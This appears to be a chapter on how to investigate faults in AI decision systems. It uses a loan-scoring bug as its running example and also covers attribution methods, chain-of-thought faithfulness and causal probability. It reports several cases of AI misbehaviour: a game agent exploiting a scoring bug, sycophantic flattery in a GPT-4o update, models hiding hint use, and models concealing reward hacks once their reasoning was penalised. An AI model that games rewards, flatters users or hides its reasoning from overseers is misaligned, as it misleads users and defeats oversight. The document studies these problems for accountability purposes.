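There are three candidates for the blame, and changing any one of them would probably end the failure:

- The game has a fault, since finishing a level should lead to the next one. Repairing its code would remove the extra points.
- The reward was the score, which stopped measuring good play once the bug was in use. A reward for finishing levels would have given the agent no reason to stay on the first.
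- The agent's weights produce the hopping. Other weights would play differently, but training had done exactly what the researchers set it to do, which was to find weights that score highly.

Someone maintaining the game needs to know about the fault in its code, while a researcher comparing agents needs a better measure, because the next agent may find a different bug. Nobody needs to call the agent defective, just as Tomas's lender doesn't need to call its model defective for fitting the fraud records.

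Researchers run old Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, so the fault may be in the emulator rather than the game's code. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes emulator faults found by chance, including one that kept *BattleZone* from ever ending. Playing the agent's recorded joystick moves on an original console could show whether the fault was in the game or the emulator.

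Another agent repeatedly jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy into following it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this as an exploit of the game's design, in which the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to get another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls it a bug and says the game fails to count the lost life. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues' original account is right, every rule worked as written, and the only problem is that nobody intended the game to reward this.

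The agent that scored a million got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs, even though its weights were the same and the starting conditions differed only slightly. The average score, 263,242, was not typical of either the good runs or the bad ones.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

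OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in unusual detail. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

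An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores for the two answers haven't changed.

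OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence because the new signal also rewarded users' approval, so the trial had the same bias it was meant to detect. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users. The company later called that the wrong decision.

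Something in the update must have caused the behaviour, since the previous version did not show it, but it is much less certain which part was responsible. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may each have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the tests did not measure sycophancy, so they couldn't show which change made the model more flattering. OpenAI does not report retraining the model with one change left out. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models.

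Willison (2025) called the incident "an AI personality bug". The word "bug" is partly accurate, because people chose the reward signals and a badly chosen setting is a fault, but nobody wrote the flattery into the code.

### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI traced a sillier habit much more convincingly. Its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, according to *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and the engineers found that most uses of the word came from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore used the word about 78 times as often as any other response.

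The Nerdy instructions, which asked for playful language, could have caused this. To look for a cause in training, the engineers compared pairs of answers to the same task, one with a creature and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answer with the creature higher.

That still left the goblins in ordinary conversations, where this reward had never applied. The engineers followed the habit through training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. They think that the model carried the rewarded style over to other situations, and that reusing its answers as training examples then strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5's training examples did contain many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

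The case is stronger than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI identified a specific reward, showed that it favoured the habit, and found that the habit grew while the reward was in use. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones is weaker. Its rate rose in both, but something else could have caused both increases.

Before OpenAI found the reward, someone might have called the goblins *emergent*, a common word for behaviour that appears in training without anyone having designed it. The word is accurate, but it doesn't explain the behaviour. It means only that nobody knows which part of training was responsible. An engineer who knows that the Nerdy reward favours goblins knows what to remove.

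### Separating learned causes from coded ones

Three tests can show whether a behaviour comes from training or from the code that runs the model. For the lender's three applicants, they would give these scores:

| Test | Mara | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Older weights, same code | 550 | 660 | 550 |
| Same weights, second implementation of the code | 660 | 550 | 550 |
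| Retrained without the fraudsters' loans | 550 | 660 | 550 |

Mara's score recovers only when the code changes, and Tomas's only when the weights change. Ines's score recovers in neither case, because a programmer working from the same policy would again count one month's pay as her yearly income. When neither change helps, the specification is worth examining next.

To find out when the behaviour appeared, the engineer can run the same input through successive *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training, without changing the code. This takes little more effort than any other rerun if the checkpoints exist. KataGo's developers publish theirs, but a company that keeps only its current model can't do the test.

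If the behaviour appears only with newer weights, its cause lies somewhere in training. That cause can still be a coding mistake, such as the bug that let the copies of BLOOM's layers drift apart. KataGo's developers reduced a similar risk in June 2025 by releasing a version less likely to produce invalid numbers, which could bias the games it contributed to training. Otherwise, a fault in one version's code could have become learned behaviour in the next and remained there after the code was fixed.

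If the behaviour disappears when the same weights run on a second implementation, the fault is probably in the software that runs the model. If it persists, the weights are the likely source, though two implementations can share a mistake. In one release, KataGo's developers warned that a new network might compute incorrect values in the edition for TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks, but that users of the other editions should be unaffected. A player who saw a strange move could have checked it in another edition within minutes. Where no second implementation exists, writing one may take weeks for a large model.

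**Retraining without the suspected reward or examples** is the only test that shows directly whether they were necessary for the behaviour. Retraining the lender's small formula takes seconds. Tseng and colleagues' transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, which would cost about $13,500 at an assumed dollar per GPU-hour. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took over 15,000 GPU-days, or more than $360,000 at the same price.

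One retraining may not be enough either, because training involves chance. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their Q\*bert agent three times with the same settings, and only one agent learned to collect a million points. If a behaviour appears in a third of training runs, a single retraining without the suspected ingredient has a two-in-three chance of not showing it, even if the ingredient is irrelevant. It takes eight retrainings to bring the chance that none of them shows it below 5%, since (2/3)⁸ is about 4%. Eight runs of the transformer would cost about $108,000, and eight of the KataGo network about $2.9 million.

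A substitute that takes less computing is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model a little further. OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, written as though some fact were true, to study whether the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its graders' preferences. An engineer could in the same way fine-tune one copy of a model with the Nerdy reward and another without it. If only the first began to mention goblins, that would show that the reward can cause the habit. It would still be an inference that the reward caused the habit in the original model, because that model's training included many other things.

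Companies also have a practical reason not to run the decisive test. To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training examples. Making both changes is a sensible way to repair a model, but if the goblins disappear from the next one, that alone won't show which change was needed.

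## What explanations can and cannot tell an inquiry

Explanations are far cheaper than retraining a large model to find out why it does something, which can cost millions of dollars. A lender can calculate how much each fact about an applicant lowered the score, a language model can generate an explanation of its output, and researchers can trace some of the calculations inside a network. But these explanations mostly cover the model, and the fault may be in another part of the decision system. They can also be wrong about the model.

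### Dividing a score among its causes

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it. A common method uses *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. For a loan score it works like this:

1. Choose a baseline to compare the applicant with. Say the lender's typical applicant has r = 0.5 (a loan of half a year's income) and m = 0 (no missed payments), which gives a score of 680.
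2. Replace the baseline values with the applicant's own, one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step.
3. Do this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each input.

With the unit mistake in place, Mara has r = 3 and m = 1. Replacing r first lowers the score from 680 to 580, and then replacing m lowers it to 550. In the other order, the score goes from 680 to 650 to 550. Either way, r accounts for −100 and m for −30.

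The order matters only if the inputs interact. Suppose the formula also subtracted 20 × r × m, so that missed payments counted for more on a large loan. Mara would score 490, which is 190 points below the baseline:

| Order | Change from r | Change from m |
|---|---|---|
| r first | −100 | −90 |
| m first | −150 | −40 |
| Average (the Shapley values) | −125 | −65 |

A model with 40 inputs has about a trillion combinations of replaced and unreplaced values, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample.

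Under the lender's actual formula, the three applicants with identical letters would get these explanations, each starting from 680:

| | Loan relative to income | Missed payment | Empty telephone box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | −100 | −30 | 0 | 550 |
| Tomas | +10 | −30 | −110 | 550 |
| Ines | −100 | −30 | 0 | 550 |

The method is useful for Tomas, because anyone who reads his explanation will find a 110-point deduction for an empty telephone field odd. For Mara, it gives a clear explanation of a wrong number, since r would have raised her score by 10 points if the code had read her income correctly. Her explanation is identical to Ines's, although Mara's refusal comes from a bug and Ines's from a policy.

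The choice of baseline can even reverse the explanation. Suppose the lender compares Mara only with other applicants whose pay came from the payroll company. The unit mistake multiplies their r by twelve as well, so a typical 0.5 becomes 6 and the baseline score drops to 460. Mara's 3 is now low by comparison, and the explanation shows a gain of 120 points for borrowing so little.

Shapley values can't reveal the unit mistake because they take the model's inputs as given. A much simpler addition to the letter, the yearly income the lender used (4,000), would let Mara see the problem at once. Any right she has to an explanation is more useful to her if the explanation includes the figures the lender used.

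### Testing explanations on known bugs

The case for attribution is stronger when the problem is in the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that explanations can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons, which accuracy scores don't catch. For example, a model might identify cows by the grass behind them and still score well if the test photos were all taken in fields.

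*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) applied several explanation methods to models with known bugs. The methods revealed a model that relied on a misleading background, but they could not conclusively identify training examples with wrong labels. One group of methods failed a more basic test that reset some of a trained network's weights to untrained values. Their explanations didn't depend at all on the weights in the network's higher layers, so they could not have shown a fault there.

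Adebayo's study also found that people who were shown attributions failed to identify the defective models and relied mainly on the models' predictions. That is discouraging for detecting silent failures, in which the prediction looks fine.

Explanations also work better when people know what to look for. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they have often confirmed a misleading signal that people already suspected, but they seem less effective at revealing an unexpected one. Someone also has to look at the right cases. If a manager at Mara's lender read the explanations for 20 random applications, there would be a 96% chance that none involved payroll data.

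### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. The text is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers test this by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's explanation mentions what changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. A model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the researchers assume that the hint caused the change and look for it in the chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended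 to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a thorough-looking explanation was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a justification for the wrong answer, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

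Young repeated the basic experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do reliably better. The result also depended on who was judging:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to a keyword search backed by three other models |
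|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label on the question gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows why the judges disagree. The keyword search accepts any passage that mentions the professor's view. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that view, which is harder when the model mentions the professor and then argues for the same option for other reasons.

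DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young's study also used only one run with each hint and one without. A hosted model can change its answer for no visible reason even at temperature zero, so some of the 10,276 changes may have had nothing to do with the hint. An inquiry therefore can't look up a general rate of honesty and apply it to the model it is investigating.

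An inquiry needs the chain of thought itself, not just the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A short text can't include everything that happened in a large network. The professor's opinion might lead a model to think of arguments for B, and those arguments might then produce the answer, even if the text never mentions the professor. They found evidence that hints can influence the answer through the written steps in this way. In some models, more than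 half of the texts that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. More computation also raised the share of hints mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings.

The objection is a good one, and an investigator should not call every omission a lie. But it is less help to the person who lost the loan, because an explanation that omits the root cause misdirects the inquiry just as a false one would.

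The problem also occurs in ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it by, for example, asking a model opposite questions. If the model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its supporting arguments must be wrong, and the arguments may not have determined the answers. An investigator can run this check on a disputed system without knowing the correct answer.

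Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have exposed Mara's bug. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model but kept the faulty code that prepares the data. The model would receive a yearly income of 4,000 and write that a loan of three times the applicant's income is too risky, which would be its real and complete reason.

A written account can also make an investigator more likely to miss a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules of a simulated task. Exame reports that the checker missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report on the test doesn't give the number of logs or explain the result. The institute mentions the risk that related models miss the same problems. In other experiments, though, reading the chain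 of thought helped checkers find problems that weren't evident from the actions alone. So it seems sensible to judge the actions first and read the reasons afterwards.

### A penalty in the wrong place

A chain of thought is also less useful as evidence if training has taught the model what not to write. In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward in training through a shortcut that nobody intended, as the Q\*bert agent did. A company might try to stop this by penalizing shortcuts. If the penalty applies to the written reasoning as well, the model can avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

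Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

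Anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. Suppose it hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, and that this number rose to 1,260, in proportion to the signs of hacking in its solutions. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from 888 to about 801.

The training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change in the writing. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, its mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But the run Google analysed was small and not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

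The finding fits an earlier experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), in which penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent.

Companies have also accidentally graded the reasoning while training models they released. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had scored the chain of thought in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. ("CoT" means chain of thought, and "RL" means reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The company found no clear loss of useful information in the reasoning but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis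 and notes that Anthropic had done the same with three models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for one of them, Claude Mythos Preview.

This kind of bug is especially awkward for an inquiry because any effect stays in the model's weights after engineers correct the training code. OpenAI discovered its mistake only through a new automated check, after the models were in use. The records of a model's version should therefore include whether anything in training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and an investigator should ask for this information before relying on the reasoning text.

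A model's written reasoning may also cover less of its work in future. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers recommend also examining a model's actions, results and internal processes.

### Looking inside: 36 + 59

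Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal processes of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. A single unit in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret. Their method gets round this in four steps:

1. Train a *replacement model* that imitates parts of the original but has 30 million units of its own, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a sum ending in 5.
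2. Give it a prompt, and calculate how strongly the active units influence one another and the next word.
3. Remove the weak connections and group similar units. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*.
4. Test the diagram by suppressing or exchanging those units' effects in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised rule that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

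The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two parallel calculations as before, and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. The school method also gives 95, so nobody could have caught the mismatch by checking the sum.

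The model also used the last-digit rule when it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It worked out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the unit for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This rerun, with one internal part swapped, is much better evidence than the diagram alone.

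The same approach works on some questions closer to real decisions. For a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, the model's suggested question was about problems with her vision. Units associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name it. When the researchers suppressed those units, the suggested question was about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem, the model's other candidate diagnosis. In another medical example, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing one diagnosis with another.

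### How much of the calculation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Researchers can choose prompts for which the method works, but an inquiry has to explain the decision that somebody is complaining about.

The graphs also have gaps by design. They trace the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the differences appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method doesn't explain the model's *attention patterns*, which determine how information moves from one word to another, because it treats them as fixed. Each graph explains only one piece of output. If a decision came after 3,000 tokens of written reasoning, investigators would have to choose which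 tokens to trace, and they might miss the one with the mistake.

A replacement model also imitates only one particular model, so outsiders would need access to that model's weights and a replacement trained for it. Mara's lender is unlikely to have these if it rents a language model from another company. A graph of the model's calculations would also start from the yearly income of 4,000, as the Shapley values did.

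### Using explanations as leads

Explanations should not be treated as proof, but they can suggest where to look, and a rerun can then test the suggestion. This can save many runs. If a language model scores applications with 40 fields and each field takes 60 runs to test, testing every field separately takes 2,400 runs. If an attribution puts the right field among its top three, testing those three takes 180.

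However, a rerun can miss the fault if it tests the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer checks Mara's attribution by changing r from 3 to 0.5. Her score rises to 650 and the lender approves the loan. The test confirms that r caused the refusal, and an engineer who stopped there would report that Mara had asked for too much money. To find the fault, the engineer has to trace the 3 back to the payroll company's message.

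Investigators can also test a model's written reasons. In work that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the text varied considerably between tasks. If a model gives the same answer after an investigator reverses a key step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

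Without such tests, a plausible explanation is weak evidence, because people and language models can produce one for almost anything. If the story about Kasparov is true, for example, he found a deep reason for a chess move that was caused by a bug.

### How much weight to give each kind

An exact attribution, calculated from the recorded inputs, is good evidence of how the model's score depended on those inputs, relative to the stated baseline. It doesn't show that the inputs were right, so an investigator should check every input value in it against the original data before discussing the reasons for the score. Investigators should give less weight to methods that only estimate the attribution, or whose results don't change when the model does.

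With written reasoning, an admission deserves more weight than silence. If a model writes that it used a leaked answer key, that is worth testing at once. How much silence proves depends on how often the model mentions such things. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hint changed the answer, and that the model never mentions a hint it didn't use:

| How often the model mentions a hint that changed its answer | Chance that the hint changed the answer, if the text doesn't mention it |
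|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time. At that rate, a hint's absence from an explanation is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. At 90%, its absence would be useful evidence, but only if somebody had measured that rate on the same model with a similar kind of hint. If training penalised the model's reasoning, an investigator should assume a low rate until new tests show otherwise.

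An attribution graph is a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model changes the output as the graph predicts. After that, it is good evidence that one mechanism was at work on one prompt, though other mechanisms may have contributed to the same answer.

If an explanation conflicts with a careful set of reruns, the inquiry should rely on the reruns. Suppose a model's explanation gives a missed payment as the reason for refusing Tomas, but the model still refuses him in all 60 runs without the missed payment and approves him in all 60 runs with the telephone box filled in. The inquiry should then investigate the empty box as the cause.

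## Showing that the fault changed the outcome

Finding a fault doesn't settle what it did to anyone. The lender can admit that its code misread payroll figures and still insist that it would have refused Mara anyway. To answer that, an inquiry has to show that the fault was present when the system made the decision, that it changed the output, and that the changed output changed the outcome. Each of these can fail while the ones before it hold:

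| Applicant | Fault in the code? | Did it change the score? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in her own income | Yes | No, because the payroll code never ran | No |
| Payroll data, four missed payments | Yes | Yes, from 570 to 460 | No, because the lender refuses both scores |
| Payroll data, officer asked for a payslip | Yes | Yes, from 660 to 550 | No, because the officer saw the mistake and approved the loan |
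| Mara | Yes | Yes, from 660 to 550 | Yes |

Investigators can answer the first question from the version history and the second by rerunning the system with the fault corrected. The third depends on what people did, which a rerun can't reproduce.

### The but-for test

Under the *but-for test*, a fault caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The investigator removes the fault, leaves everything else as it was at the time of the decision, and checks whether the outcome changes. If the lender corrected the unit mistake in Mara's application but also switched to a newer, more lenient model, it could not tell from an approval whether the mistake had changed the outcome.

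The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. For the applicant who had both the unit mistake and the empty telephone box, removing just one would not have changed the refusal, so neither passes the test, although she would have got the loan with both removed. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several AI agents, calls this the laundering problem: with enough redundant causes, removing any single agent changes almost nothing, so no agent appears responsible. It proposes removing agents in groups as well as singly, up to a stated group size. If the search finds nothing, the report must give that limit and must not present the result as an exoneration.

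*AUDITA* (2026), a similar design, grades causes by their degree of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. The unit mistake gets 1 in Mara's case and 1/2 in the case with two faults. The grades needn't add up to 1, because they aren't shares of the blame. If three officers decide by majority and all vote to refuse someone, each officer's grade is 1/2.

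Sometimes one cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose a faulty fraud filter rejects a loan application before the system calculates a score, and the unit mistake would have caused a rejection a minute later. Without the filter, the applicant would still have been rejected, so the filter fails the but-for test even though it stopped the loan. To handle such cases, *AUDITA* first discards any candidate whose effect never reached the outcome, here the unit mistake. It also reports a cause only after a replay has confirmed it.

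When a person acts on the system's output, that person may claim afterwards that the fault made no difference. Mara's loan officer may say that he distrusted her employer and would have refused her even at 660. He has a motive to say so, and he may also believe it. His other decisions are better evidence. If he approved 48 of the 50 applicants who scored around 660 that month, his claim is weak unless his notes from the day mention the employer. The lender could also include Mara's corrected file among the usual cases of officers who know nothing about the dispute, though this would only show what a typical officer would do.

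Showing that the fault changed the outcome is harder still when the outcome depends on how somebody reacted, as in the dispute over whether Deep Blue's bug unsettled Kasparov. Running corrected code could show which rook move the machine would have played in game 1, but not how Kasparov would have played game 2 after seeing that move. If Mara was refused a loan and then borrowed elsewhere at a much higher rate, a rerun can't show that she would have taken the first loan, but messages and bank records from before she knew about the fault might.

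### Thirty flips in ten thousand

Suppose the lender handled 10,000 applications while its code had a fault, and kept complete records. It reruns them all with the faulty code to check that the results match the records, then reruns them with the corrected code. Comparing the two runs shows that the fault changed the score for 200 applications and the decision for 30 of those.

The fault therefore flipped 0.3% of all decisions and 15% of those it touched. The lender will probably prefer the first figure and the applicants' lawyers the second. Neither matters much to an individual, because this system is deterministic and the lender can identify the 30 applicants whose decisions changed. Using the 15% figure alone, someone would conclude that each applicant whose decision the fault touched had probably lost nothing, which would be wrong for those 30.

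The lender should count flips in each direction. If 26 of the 30 were wrong refusals and 4 were wrong approvals, the total number of refusals rose by only 22. With 15 of each, the total wouldn't have changed, and a manager watching the approval rate would have seen no sign of the fault.

A flipped decision also doesn't prove that the applicant suffered a loss, since some of the 26 may have got the same loan from another bank the next day. And if the lender sets interest rates by score, some of the 170 whose decision stayed the same may have paid too much for years.

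### When chance plays a part

Now suppose a language model makes the decision. It refuses a particular applicant in 59 of 100 reruns with the fault and in 38 of 100 without it. (The section on reruns explained why identical runs can differ.) The model's original decision was to refuse her, and she wants to know whether the fault caused it.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define the quantity needed here, the *probability of necessity*, as the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. They show that observed frequencies usually can't determine this probability exactly but can limit it to a range.

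To see why, treat the random events in a run as its luck, and imagine 100 equally likely kinds of luck. Each falls into one of four groups, according to what the model would decide with the fault and without it. We know that 59 lead to refusal with the fault and 38 without it, but not how far the 59 and the 38 overlap. The two extremes are:

| Kinds of luck | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
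| Refused either way | 38 | 0 |
| Refused only with the fault | 21 | 59 |
| Refused only without the fault | 0 | 38 |
| Approved either way | 41 | 3 |
| Probability of necessity | 21/59 = 36% | 59/59 = 100% |

She was refused with the fault in place, so her luck was one of the 59 in the first two rows. The fault was necessary if it was in the second row. That row can't hold fewer than 59 − 38 = 21, which gives the lower bound:

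(0.59 − 0.38) / 0.59 ≈ 0.36

The upper bound is the smaller of 0.59 and 0.62 (1 − 0.38), divided by 0.59, which is 100%. These figures therefore don't rule out that the fault was necessary in every case.

The bounds assume that nothing except the fault differs between the two sets of runs. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity, and it is usually the assumption most likely to fail when the data are observational. Reruns largely avoid the problem because the investigator decides which runs have the fault. The reruns must also reproduce the conditions of the original decision.

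If the fault can never turn a refusal into an approval, the third row is empty and the probability is exactly 36%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for a unit mistake in the lender's formula, which can only lower a score. It is much less safe for a language model, where a small change in the input can produce a very different text. Dropping the assumption can only help the applicant, because 36% then becomes a minimum.

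Even so, 36% may not be enough if she has to show that the fault was more likely than not to blame. The lower bound passes 50% only if the fault more than doubles the chance of refusal, which here would take more than 76 refusals in 100. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required such a doubling, and call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A ratio below two leaves open whether the fault was probably to blame.

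A hundred runs of each kind are also too few to estimate the lower bound precisely. Its 95% interval is about 13% to 52%. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would be 29% to 41%.

More runs can't close the gap between 36% and 100%, but more knowledge about the original decision can. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this idea in general. Say the system first picks one of two sets of instructions at random, and the reruns divide like this:

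| Instructions | Refused with the fault | Refused without it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 78% |
| B | 14 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 0% |
| Both | 59 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 36% |

If her record shows that the system used A, the fault was probably necessary for the outcome. If the lender didn't store which instructions the system used, she has only the 36% figure.

### Replaying the same luck

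In principle, an investigator could replay the original random numbers with the fault removed, which would give a single answer for this applicant instead of a range. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to replay the numbers in open models by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. In the paper's illustration, a model's first answer gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If somebody changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh random numbers, the next words are thanks to the user for asking. With the original numbers, the continuation describes purple as the colour of lavender, which follows the structure of the first answer.

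However, Chatzi and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices. Suppose the program makes the decision using a single random number u between 0 and 1.

- One program always refuses when u is below the probability of refusal. With the fault it refuses below 0.59, and without it below 0.38. An applicant whose u was 0.2 would have lost either way, and one whose u was 0.5 lost because of the fault. Over all refusals, the probability of necessity is 36%.
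- Another program puts the likelier option first. With the fault, that is refusal, so it refuses below 0.59. Without the fault, approval is likelier, so it approves below 0.62. Every applicant it refused with the fault would have got the loan, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Both programs refuse 59% of the time with the fault and 38% without it, so you couldn't distinguish them by rerunning them with new random numbers, however many times you did it. Once the random numbers are fixed, what would have happened to someone's claim without the fault depends on the order of a list inside the program, odd as that seems.

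Chatzi and colleagues choose a method that keeps the original token unless the change made it less likely relative to some alternative. With two options, this gives 36%. An inquiry should use the method that the real system used, even if that method is arbitrary. If nobody stored the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer values that fit the text the model produced. But many values fit the same text, so the result is again a range of possible alternatives.

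### Michigan: 62,784 fraud findings

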